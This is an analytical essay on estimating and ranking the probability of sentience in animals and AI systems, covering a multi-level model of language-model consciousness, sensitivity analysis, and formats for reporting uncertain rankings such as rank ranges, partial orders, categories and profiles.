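Each theory belongs to the coarsest level that includes everything consciousness depends on, according to that theory. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate this with simulations. A simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, because a hurricane consists of wind and water, but a simulated calculator really adds. People will favour level 2 if they think consciousness is like addition, and a deeper level if they think it is like a hurricane.

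Global workspace theory, recurrent processing theory and predictive processing each appear on two levels. A supporter of global workspace theory can hold that broadcasting information is a computation (level 2), or that it requires physical parts that act on one another at the same time (level 3). Under the more generous of the two readings of the evidence described below, chatbots have a probability of at least 0.98 on level 2 and almost zero on level 3 (own calculation). Two supporters of the theory could therefore reach opposite conclusions about chatbots.

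### From indicators to one probability

The calculation has four steps.

1. Mark each of the 37 indicators as present or absent.
2. For each level, use its indicators to update the probability that the system has whatever organisation would be enough for consciousness according to that level's theories.
3. Pass evidence between neighbouring levels. By default, a system that has the required organisation on one level has a 0.8 probability of having it on the next coarser level, and a system that lacks it has a 0.2 probability.
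4. Multiply each level's probability by the credence (degree of belief) that this level is the one that matters, and add up the results.

In symbols, the last step is

P(conscious) = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + c₃p₃ + c₄p₄ + c₅p₅

where c₁ is the credence in level 1, p₁ is the system's probability on level 1 after all the evidence, and so on. The credences sum to one. This is an ordinary weighted sum with levels in place of markers, so dominance and break-even weights work in the usual way.

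Evidence about one level has less effect on levels further along the chain. If a system certainly has the organisation required on level 4, and nothing else is known about the coarser levels, the probability that it has the required organisation is 0.8 on level 3, 0.68 on level 2 and 0.61 on level 1 (own calculation).

Chandaria and colleagues also describe a strict version that replaces the 0.8 with 1. A system's probability then cannot fall from finer to coarser levels, so moving credence towards behaviour could never lower its estimate. They reject this version because of complete locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious patient is totally paralysed and cannot show consciousness through behaviour.

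### The same chatbots at 0.001 and 0.793

Chandaria and colleagues give two readings of the public evidence about language models. The optimist accepts most of the behavioural indicators and five of the seven computational ones, leaving out a lasting self-model and a model of the system's own modelling. Part of the support comes from research on the internal activity of trained models, such as Lindsey's experiments, in which some models could detect and name a concept that the experimenter had inserted into that activity. The optimist concedes levels 3 to 5, except perhaps for one indicator about social interaction.

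The sceptic accepts that chatbots pass conversational tests for consciousness, which they were in effect trained to pass by imitating people, but rejects every other indicator.

| System | Equal credence | Levels 1 and 2 favoured | Levels 4 and 5 favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
| Language model, optimist | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| System with about half the indicators, chosen at random | 0.294 | 0.347 | 0.275 |
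| Language model, sceptic | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Thermostat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

*Compiled from Chandaria and colleagues. Each favoured level has a credence of 40 per cent.*

The highest and lowest estimates for language models are easy to reconstruct. For the optimist, with levels 1 and 2 favoured:

0.40 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.79

For the sceptic, with levels 4 and 5 favoured:

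0.05 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.001

(The 0.99 and 0.01 are averages over levels 1 and 2, and the zeros stand for very small numbers. These values, and the 10–5–5 split of the remaining credence, are own inferences that reproduce the published totals.)

The optimist's estimate is thus almost exactly the credence placed on levels 1 and 2. Combined credences of 10, 40 and 80 per cent give estimates of 0.099, 0.397 and 0.793. Equal credence gives 0.397 because the model has five levels, and Chandaria and colleagues say that others could be added. If credence stays equal, splitting level 3 into two would lower the estimate to about 0.33, and dropping level 1, which they say few theorists now take seriously as the level that matters, would lower it to about 0.25 (own calculations).

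Some theories also require a particular material, such as carbon-based chemistry. Under these theories, an indicator counts only if the right material produces it, and the model doesn't give them a separate level. Suppose someone puts 40 per cent credence on level 2 but assigns half of that to theories that require living tissue. The highest estimate would then fall from 0.79 to about 0.6 (own calculation), although the five credences stay the same.

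The probabilities on each level are extreme partly because Chandaria and colleagues took the strength of each indicator from the Digital Consciousness Model and deliberately made it more polarised. They also treat indicators on the same level as independent, though they acknowledge that the computational ones overlap. As a crude correction, taking the square root of the odds on levels 1 and 2 would turn 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.01 into about 0.1, so the optimist and the sceptic would differ roughly tenfold on those levels rather than more than eightyfold (own approximation). Because the indicator strengths are borrowed, the two models' broadly similar results for language models don't confirm each other independently.

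### Separating credences from readings

Changing only the credences moves the estimate from 0.099 to 0.793 on the optimist's reading of the evidence, a range of 0.69, and from 0.001 to 0.009 on the sceptic's, a range of 0.008.

Changing the reading while holding the credences fixed moves the estimate by 0.78 if the credences favour levels 1 and 2, by 0.39 if they are equal, and by 0.10 if they favour levels 4 and 5.

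How much each source of disagreement matters therefore depends on the other. Changing the credences can't raise the estimate much for a system that has a low probability on every level, and the dispute about chatbots' behaviour and computations hardly matters to someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body.

Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the result for language models depends as much on the credences as on the reading. That is fair for differences in probability, where the largest effects are 0.69 and 0.78, but not for ratios. Changing the credences multiplies the estimate by about 8 on either reading, while changing the reading multiplies it by more than 80 whatever the credences (own calculations). Differences probably matter when deciding whether the probability is high enough to justify a burdensome precaution, while ratios matter when asking whether it is one in a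 hundred or one in a thousand.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based sensitivity analysis expresses these comparisons as shares of the variance in the model's results, which is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. The analyst runs the model with many combinations of inputs, then estimates what share of the variance would disappear, on average, if one input were known.

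In a small example that treats all six combinations as equally likely, the published estimates for language models have a mean of 0.217 and a variance of 0.0855.

Averaging over the three sets of credences isolates the share of the variance due to the reading. The optimist's average is 0.430 and the sceptic's is 0.005, and the variance of these two averages is 0.0451, or 53 per cent of the total. Averaging over the two readings isolates the share due to the credences. The three averages are 0.401, 0.201 and 0.050, and their variance is 0.0207, or 24 per cent of the total. The remaining 23 per cent is interaction, which arises because the effect of the credences depends on the reading (own calculations).

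Because of this interaction, researchers can't know in advance how useful it would be to settle the dispute over theories. If further research proved the sceptic right about the indicators, nearly all the variance would disappear and nobody would need to settle the credences. If it proved the optimist right, about 95 per cent of the original variance would remain, all of it due to the credences (own calculation).

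The shares depend on which inputs the analyst tries. Leaving out equal credence changes them to 45, 28 and 27 per cent. Using the logarithm of the probability, so that changes are compared as ratios, gives about 87 per cent to the reading, 13 per cent to the credences and almost nothing to interaction (own calculations).

A full analysis would vary individual indicators and draw many sets of credences. The analyst should treat the five credences as a single input, because they have to sum to one and raising one lowers others. The standard method also assumes that the inputs are independent, but people who favour computational theories may also read the computational evidence generously. If so, some of the disagreement between them and everyone else comes jointly from their credences and their reading of the evidence, and no formula can split it cleanly between the two.

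### Wide ranges with a stable order

An estimate that runs from 0.1 to 0.8 can still be useful for ranking. The order of two systems depends only on the difference between their estimates, and any change to the credences for one system must also be made for all the others.

The following example reduces the five levels to two, one coarse and one fine. F has probabilities of 0.9 on the coarse level and 0.2 on the fine level, G has 0.8 and 0.1, and H has 0.3 and 0.7.

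| System | 10% on coarse level | 50% on coarse level | 90% on coarse level |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| G | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| H | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

*Constructed example; own calculations.*

F and G have wide ranges that mostly overlap, yet F is ahead of G by exactly 0.10 at every credence. F and H change places when the credence in the coarse level is 5/11, or about 45 per cent, even though H's range is the narrowest of the three.

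Publishing only the ranges would hide this, and so would a simulation that drew the credences separately for F and G. Duffy's separate draws for each animal lose information about rankings in the same way.

In the published estimates, some pairs keep the same order under all three sets of credences, while others change order. The fly is ahead of the optimist's language model under all three, by 0.05, 0.52 and 0.88. Its lead varies widely without changing sign, so variance is a poor guide to order. The system with random indicators trails the optimist's language model under equal credence but passes it when levels 4 and 5 are favoured. If the credences move in a straight line between those two settings, the two systems tie when levels 4 and 5 together have about 55 per cent of the credence (own calculation).

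The fly ranks ahead of the language model in all three comparisons, but more weight on levels 1 and 2 could reverse the order. On those levels, the fly averages about 0.81 and the language model 0.99. The language model would overtake the fly if the two levels equally shared more than about 84 per cent of the credence (own calculation), just above the 80 per cent that Chandaria and colleagues tried. A convinced computational functionalist might well assign that much. On the sceptic's reading, however, the fly scores higher on every level, so no credences could put the language model ahead.

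Credences in theories affect the estimates for more than one system, but a reading of the evidence may affect only one. The sceptic's doubts about imitation lower the estimate for the language model and leave the fly's unchanged. The ranking of an animal and a chatbot may therefore be more sensitive to disputes about how to read the evidence than to disagreement about theories.

Two chatbots are easier to compare, because the same doubts usually apply to both. Suppose a newer chatbot has every indicator that an older one has, plus one more. In the five-level model, the extra indicator raises the probability on its own level and, through the chain, on all the others. The newer chatbot therefore ranks higher under any credences, even if people disagree about whether both belong near 0.01 or near 0.8.

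### Illustrative scores and the case for probabilities

Chandaria and colleagues compare six examples side by side but do not rank animals or AI systems. Only the human and the fly are animals, and they call the fly's indicator data "fabricated". The human and the thermostat are there to check that the model gives sensible answers in easy cases. Chandaria and colleagues warn against treating the spread for language models as an established range for the probability of consciousness.

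Even with real data, comparing the fly with a chatbot would take more work. Chandaria and colleagues recommend adjusting the strength of each indicator to the kind of system being assessed and ignoring indicators that don't apply, but their tool uses a single set of strengths based on humans. It also counts the conversational tests as absent in the fly, although tests that require language arguably don't apply to flies. Ignoring those tests would raise the fly's score on level 1 and widen its lead.

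Their case for reporting probabilities starts with the harm that errors in either direction could do. Treating unconscious systems as conscious could divert resources from people and animals and make AI systems harder to monitor, while the opposite mistake could allow suffering on a huge scale. Without a method, people rely on intuition, and chatbots are built to produce the signals that trigger it. A yes-or-no verdict would require choosing one theory, which the current evidence does not justify. A weighted probability lets people act while they still disagree, and they can update it when new findings arrive.

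Stating the assumptions also makes it clear that the optimist and the sceptic disagree about particular indicators, mostly on levels 1 and 2. Research on the internal workings of language models could settle some of these disagreements. Chandaria and colleagues call their approach "structured agnosticism".

The argument for stating the assumptions is stronger than the argument for combining them into one number. The estimate of 0.397 averages probabilities near one on two levels and near zero on three, and hardly anyone who accepts just one of those levels would put the probability near 0.4. That figure is still right for someone who divides their credence equally and has to make a decision. The interactive tool adds an 89 per cent interval to each estimate, but the interval reflects only uncertainty about the starting probability on level 5. For the optimist's language model it is too narrow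 to see, even though different credences in the levels would move the estimate to 0.099 or 0.793.

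## Whether to publish one ranking, rank ranges, categories or profiles

After scoring the candidates and varying the weights, a team must decide what to publish. The simplest choice is a single ranking. The team could also publish a range of ranks for each candidate, leave close pairs unranked, sort the candidates into categories of evidence, or give each one a profile with no total score. An example with two animals and an AI system shows how different the same results can look in these formats.

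| Candidate | Behaviour | Anatomy | Information processing | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crustacean K | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Insect L | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| AI system M | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

*Constructed example with invented scores on fixed scales; own calculations. Each column is a group of markers.*

| Format | What readers would see |
|---|---|
| Single order | K, L, M |
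| Order with rank ranges | K (1–2), L (1–3), M (1–3) |
| Partial order | K above L and M; L and M unranked |
| Evidence categories | K and L "stronger evidence"; M "weaker evidence" |
| Profiles | The three rows of scores, without the totals |

*Own calculations. The rank ranges cover all possible weightings. The partial order ranks a pair only if one leads under at least 80 per cent of weightings. The boundary between the categories is a total of 0.5 at equal weights.*

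### A single order

People can read and remember a single ranking easily, and anyone who disagrees with it knows exactly what to dispute. Its main drawback is that every difference in rank looks meaningful. The review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns that league tables can exaggerate differences between hospitals when readers take statistically insignificant gaps for real ones.

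University league tables are a good test case because governments take them seriously. Saisana and D'Hombres (2008), in *Higher Education Rankings*, examined the 88 universities in both the Shanghai ranking's top 100 and the Times Higher Education Supplement's top 200. They combined the two rankings' twelve indicators and recalculated the order in 130 scenarios, changing the indicators, the weights and the rule for combining them at the same time.

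Harvard came in the top five in every scenario, and the University of Pennsylvania always came between 11th and 15th. Osaka University's ranks were spread over ten bands, none of which contained more than 14 per cent of the scenarios. Saisana and D'Hombres concluded that no meaningful rank was possible for about 50 of the 88 universities. In *Rickety numbers*, Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011) found that conclusions about individual universities and countries were unsound, but that comparisons of large regions such as Europe and the United States were more robust. A comparison of mammals with insects might likewise hold under changes that reorder crabs and bees.

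Saisana and D'Hombres suggest revising the indicators until most universities have a reasonably narrow range of ranks. This rule would be risky for sentience markers, because a team could narrow the ranges by splitting markers or adding near-duplicates.

Publishing the weights alongside a ranking doesn't fully show how much each indicator affects it either. *Ratings and Rankings* measured the actual influence of each indicator on a composite index. In most of the cases it examined, the indicators were correlated in such a way that no set of non-negative weights could give every indicator its stated importance.

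### Rank ranges

Adding a range to each rank keeps the order and shows how far each candidate could move. According to *Funnel plots for visualizing uncertainty in the research performance of institutions* (2018), the most popular university rankings gave no indication of uncertainty, although the Leiden Ranking did.

Statisticians have worked out how to calculate such ranges when the uncertainty comes from the data. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, which became a journal article in 2024, start from the differences between candidates. One of their examples ranks five American commuting areas by how well children from poorer families do as adults. To find the range for Trenton, which has the third-highest estimate, they calculate intervals for its differences from the other four areas, wide enough that all four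 intervals should be right at once with 95 per cent confidence. One area, Linton, is clearly ahead of Trenton and one, Albany, is clearly behind. Trenton's rank therefore lies between 2 and 4. In general, if a areas are clearly ahead and b clearly behind, the range among n areas is

a + 1 to n − b

For the 2018 PISA reading tests, which compare 15-year-olds across countries, the method gives first-placed Estonia a rank range of 1 to 6 and fifth-placed South Korea a range of 1 to 12. Mexico and Colombia can only be 35th or 36th of the 36 countries. The order is therefore fairly informative at the top and bottom.

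Their results for American cities depend much more on how one measures opportunity. Among the 50 largest commuting areas, San Francisco ranks between 1 and 4 by the average adult income of children who grew up there. Because families may also differ between cities, a second measure uses only families who moved. Seattle ranks first on that measure, but its range is 1 to 44, and none of the 50 areas can be ruled out of the top five.

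A score with a wide interval can still have a narrow range of ranks. Under an alternative method, the interval for San Francisco's true value is about two thirds as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest of the 50 estimates (own calculation), yet the city's rank, considered alone, is almost certainly 1 or 2. The range of 1 to 4 is wider because it has to hold for all 50 areas at once. Publishing intervals only for the scores, as many hospital tables do, therefore tells readers little about the ranks. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* makes this point about hip and knee replacements.

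For sentience, uncertainty about weights and the interpretation of markers is usually more serious than sampling error, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it. A range from SMAA shows how far ranks move as the weights vary, without any 95 per cent guarantee. A report should state whether its ranges reflect varying weights or sampling error. Ranges that estimate sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data need care when candidates are nearly tied. PISA used this approach for its "range of ranks", and Mogstad and colleagues show that it can fail to reach its stated confidence when there are more than two candidates. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) provide software for the newer method in *csranks*.

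Ranges also discard information. In the example, L and M both have a range of 1 to 3, but L is last under 36 per cent of weightings and M under 64 per cent. Readers cannot work out the ranges from pairwise comparisons alone. K never comes last, because no single weighting puts both L and M ahead of it, although each leads K under some weightings (own calculations).

### Leaving close pairs unranked

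A partial order includes only the comparisons the team is prepared to defend. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (2021) proposes measuring the remaining uncertainty by the proportion of all possible orders that the data cannot rule out. The same measure can be applied to weightings instead of data. In the example, the weightings rule out only the two orders with K last, leaving four of the six possible orders.

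The strictest partial ranking orders two candidates only when no weighting can reverse their order. The developers of the Digital Consciousness Model tentatively endorse a full order of four candidates, but this rule would leave chickens and language models unranked relative to each other, and perhaps language models and ELIZA too.

Most teams would probably accept a lead that holds under less than 100 per cent of weightings, and would then have to choose a cut-off. At 80 per cent, K ranks above both L and M. At 85 per cent, K still ranks above L, but K and M become unranked because K leads M under only 82 per cent of weightings. M is then unranked against both K and L. Readers who take "unranked" to mean "equal" would be misled, since M cannot be equal to both when K ranks above L.

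Readers may well take an unranked pair of animals to be equal, or look for a difference between them anyway. *Interpretability, credibility, and usability of hospital-specific template matching* tested how people read reports on hospital death rates. With a standard regression-based report, they correctly interpreted 89 per cent of cases where mortality was below average, but only 32 per cent of cases where it was no different from average. A partial order of animals would need an explicit statement that the evidence does not settle the order of the unranked pairs.

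### Evidence categories

Categories are easier to use in official decisions than a full ranking, and they imply less precision. The 2021 British review of crabs and octopuses, for example, used grades from "unknown" to "very strong". Data often support only a few groups. *Nondeterministic ranking of university departments* (Bonaccorsi, 2016) found that Italian departments fell into three to seven statistically distinguishable groups, usually four to six.

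A category boundary can make a tiny difference look large. In *The problem with composite indicators*, Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018) describe a British rating of stroke care that scores hospitals on their median time to a clot-dissolving treatment. A median under 30 minutes earns 100 points and one between 30 and 40 minutes earns 90, so a difference of two seconds can change the score by ten points. They recommend interpolating between the cut-offs, so that 37 minutes would earn 93. They also cite simulations in which about 30 per cent of American hospitals would change their overall star rating from one year to the next by chance alone.

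In the example, K stays in the "stronger evidence" category under every weighting. L drops out of it under 25 per cent of weightings, and M enters it under 40 per cent (own calculations). Barclay and colleagues suggest reporting the probability that a rating is correct, too high or too low. A sentience report could instead give the share of weightings under which each candidate stays in its category.

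### How readers interpret uncertainty

Readers seem to find categories easier. *Evaluation of a new design solution for the visualisation* (Bernet, Flückiger and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 200 Swiss hospital directors, quality managers and similar professionals saw one of two displays comparing hospitals. The first showed an estimate and a 95 per cent interval for each hospital. The second used colours to mark hospitals as better than average, average or worse. In the first group, 12.8 per cent correctly identified the better and worse hospitals and one average example, compared with 55.7 per cent in the second.

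In interviews, people had often misread the interval plot as a ranking, although it cannot support one. But the colour display did not lead to better decisions on every question. When asked whether the average hospital needed to act, 45.3 per cent of people who saw the colour display correctly answered no, compared with 54.5 per cent of those who saw the intervals. The two displays also differed in layout and in the number of below-average hospitals to find, so the trial does not isolate the effect of using categories.

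Any format needs to show clearly where evidence is missing, which matters for little-studied animals such as nautiluses and beetles. *Communication of information on benefits and harms of multiple competing medical interventions* asked people to choose a drug using evidence on several outcomes. Of those who saw a standard summary table, 26 per cent chose correctly and 21 per cent overlooked missing evidence. With the best of the three formats, the "Vitruvian plot", 53 per cent chose correctly and 4 per cent overlooked missing evidence.

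Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran twelve studies in which 17,615 participants chose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, people were more likely to follow the adviser when the forecast came with a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. These results should reassure researchers who worry that admitting uncertainty will make people ignore them, but people may follow a forecast without understanding its interval. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) found that people overestimated a treatment's effect when they saw intervals for the average result instead of the wider intervals for individual outcomes. A narrow range that covers only one source of uncertainty could similarly make a sentience ranking look more certain than it is.

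### Profiles with no total

All the formats so far assume that some overall comparison makes sense. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, reject that assumption for questions such as whether an octopus is more conscious than a bee. They distinguish five dimensions:

- perceptual richness, or how finely an animal consciously perceives things through each sense;
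- evaluative richness, or how finely its experiences vary in how good or bad they feel;
- unity, or how far its experiences at one moment belong to a single perspective;
- temporality, or how far its experiences connect over time, including memories and plans;
- selfhood, or how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world.

Birch, Schnell and Clayton begin with the scale on which doctors place patients with brain injuries, from coma to conscious wakefulness. Critics object that this scale leaves out important differences between patients. Birch and his colleagues expect species to differ in even more ways, so a single scale would have to hide some of the differences. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed vision. Crows and their relatives show strong evidence of planning, but birds lack the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects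 the two halves of a mammal's brain, so their experience may be less unified.

This is a good reason not to call one species "more conscious" than another without further explanation. Some comparisons are still possible, and Birch, Schnell and Clayton hope that a standard set of tests will eventually rank species on each dimension. They also say that one species has richer visual experience overall than another if it does better on all three components of visual richness, which are how much it sees at once, what differences it can detect, and how well it categorises what it sees. This is the dominance rule from decision analysis, applied within one dimension. They suggest comparing species on each component separately if the components correlate poorly.

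A ranking's purpose can also determine how much weight each dimension gets, which the concept of consciousness alone does not. Someone who wants to prevent suffering might care a great deal about evaluative richness and very little about smell. So "Which animal can suffer more?" could have an answer even if "Which animal is more conscious?" does not.

Profiles take more effort to read, and they are not yet very precise. Birch, Schnell and Clayton describe their own charts for elephants, crows and cephalopods as conjectures and say that researchers can't yet measure all five dimensions numerically. The number of dimensions is also open to dispute. According to *All animals are conscious in their own way*, a later framework by Dung and Newen has ten.

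### What experience is like and whether there is any

The five dimensions describe how experience may vary among conscious beings. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* applies them to crows and their relatives to describe what these birds' experience might be like if they are conscious, without arguing that they are. Dung and Newen separate the distribution question (which animals are conscious) from the phenomenological question (how their experiences differ).

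So the multidimensional argument does not undermine a ranking by probability of sentience. A bee's experience and an octopus's may differ in ways that no scale captures, but someone can still think it 80 per cent likely that the octopus has experiences and 45 per cent likely that the bee does. But those probabilities rest on several kinds of marker, and publishing only the final figure would hide any conflicts between them. A profile of evidence, like the three rows at the start of this section, shows those conflicts. It is different from a profile of experience. M's score of 0.9 for information processing is a reason, under certain theories, to think M might be conscious, but it does not show that M's experience would be rich.

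### The case for a total

Funders and regulators often have to compare candidates even if researchers decline to. Suppose a foundation sees only the profiles of K, L and M and has one grant to give to the candidate with the best evidence of sentience. On a weighted sum, M ranks above K only if information processing gets more than 4/7 of the weight, and L ranks above K only if anatomy gets more than 2/3 (own calculations). The foundation's choice therefore implies limits on the weights, even if it never discussed them.

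Those implicit weights may be no better than the ones a research team would have published. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) argues that ordinary people's weighting of the cues of consciousness is systematically lopsided. Critics can at least challenge a published weight. Declining to choose weights can also leave default ones in place. England's health service gave all the questions in a patient survey equal weight because it had no "robust, objective evidence base" for other weights, but Barclay and colleagues point out that it had no such evidence for equal weights either.

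However, a choice reveals weights only if the chooser is responding to the evidence of sentience. Foundations also consider costs, their own expertise and whether a campaign is likely to succeed. Some may think two kinds of evidence cannot be compared, and so toss a coin or divide the grant equally. These policies are coherent, but anyone who follows them should say so.

Barclay and colleagues suggest a compromise in which readers set the weights on a web page and see the results change. For sentience, this would let supporters of any theory see what that theory implies. Readers could also easily adjust the weights until a favourite animal came first, so the page should show what share of the possible weightings gives the same result.

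### Decisions that need an order and decisions that need a threshold

Granting legal protection usually requires a threshold. A government deciding whether to require that crabs be stunned before slaughter needs to know whether crabs are likely enough to be sentient to justify the cost. If the rule costs 1 unit and would prevent 10 units of suffering in sentient crabs, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of sentience is above 0.1. Whether crabs rank above or below bees is irrelevant. The threshold would be 0.5 for a rule that costs 5 units and prevents the same suffering (own calculation). Different protections can therefore need different thresholds, and two animals may both be well above all of them even if their order is very uncertain.

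Defining the threshold by rank would bring back the problem. In a housing experiment in Seattle and the surrounding county, researchers helped poorer families move to neighbourhoods with estimated upward mobility in roughly the top third. When Mogstad and colleagues tested this definition on 397 neighbourhoods, they could not exclude a single one from the true top third with 95 per cent confidence. Even when they tightened the definition to the top four, the neighbourhood with the lowest estimate remained a possible member. (The experimenters also made forecasts designed to reduce the noise, which Mogstad and colleagues did not test.)

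With better data, a cut-off by rank can work. Among the 50 largest commuting areas, only those ranked 20th or better could belong to the top third and only those ranked 31st or worse to the bottom third, so no area could belong to both. But a law that protected the top third of a list of species would have another fault, because adding several animals with strong evidence could remove protection from an animal whose own evidence had not changed.

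Dividing a fixed budget requires comparing species, though often not by probability of sentience alone. Suppose species K has a 0.6 probability of sentience and species L has 0.4, but the money that helps one K animal would help two L animals. The expected number of sentient animals helped is then 0.6 for K and 0.8 for L (own calculation), so a charity should consider L first unless K can suffer much more.

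The most useful order for allocating a research budget might be almost the reverse of the sentience ranking. If a government protects animals whose probability of sentience is above 0.2, another study of an animal at 0.9 will rarely change its policy, but a study of one at 0.15 could. A funder would therefore want to know which estimates new evidence could move across a threshold, and a single ranking by total score doesn't show that.

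### A sample report

A fuller report on K, L and M might contain the scores from the start of this section and the two tables below.

| Candidate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0% |
| L | 11.1% | 53.2% | 35.7% |
| M | 18.4% | 17.3% | 64.3% |

*Rank acceptabilities, with all weightings of the three groups equally likely; own calculations.*

| Pair | Winning share of the first | Weights that reverse the order |
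|---|---|---|
| K and L | 88.9% | Anatomy above 67% |
| K and M | 81.6% | Information processing above 57% |
| L and M | 64.3% | Information processing above a limit between 29% and 50% |

*Own calculations. The limit for L and M is 29 per cent if behaviour has all the remaining weight and 50 per cent if anatomy has it.*

M comes first more often than L, but L beats M head to head in most of the weight space.

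The scores also need checking. Suppose reviewers disagree about how much of M's behaviour is imitation of people, so its behaviour score could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. At equal weights, M ranks above L if that score exceeds 0.6. It would need more than 0.9 to rank above K, so this dispute alone can't change first place.

The report should then list the assumptions that these calculations leave untested, and say what would happen under alternatives where possible:

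- **Grouping.** The team treats behaviour as one group. Splitting it into two groups with the same scores would raise K's winning share over M from 82 to 92 per cent.
- **Missing data.** Half of L's information-processing markers have no data, and the team counted them as absent. Averaging only the markers with data would raise L's score in that column from 0.4 to 0.8 and put L ahead of K at equal weights, by 0.67 to 0.63.
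- **Meaning of the markers.** The team assumes that a marker is equally good evidence in an animal and in an AI system.

*Own calculations.*

The missing data matter most here because they could most easily change the leader. A team that published only the weight test, in which K leads L under 89 per cent of weightings, would leave this out.

### The objection that such tables give false precision

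One objection is that a figure like 70.5 per cent is absurdly precise when reviewers chose the scores by judgement. The decimals also make a simulation result look like a measurement, and readers may mistake 89 per cent for the probability that K is more likely to be sentient than L.

A single ranking has the same problem in a worse form, because it uses the same doubtful scores to put K above L without qualification. Removing the percentages would hide the imprecision without reducing it. Decimals are useful in a technical appendix, where they help readers check the arithmetic, but a summary needs only "about nine in ten of the weightings tried". The weights that reverse the order are usually safer to emphasise than the percentages, because they do not depend on how likely anyone considers each weighting.

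The objection is much stronger when reviewers can't defend the scores even roughly. If they know only that K shows more of some markers than L, scoring them 0.8 and 0.6 adds information that nobody has. Reviewers should instead compare the candidates marker by marker, rank a pair only if one candidate does at least as well as the other on every marker, and leave the remaining pairs unranked.

Officials might also treat a wide range as permission to do nothing. Barclay and colleagues acknowledge that people may dismiss a rating as meaningless if its interval spans several categories. When a decision depends on a threshold, the best protection against this is to report the threshold alongside the range. If an animal's estimated probability of sentience runs from 0.3 to 0.9, its rank is very uncertain, but every value in that range justifies a precaution with a threshold of 0.1.
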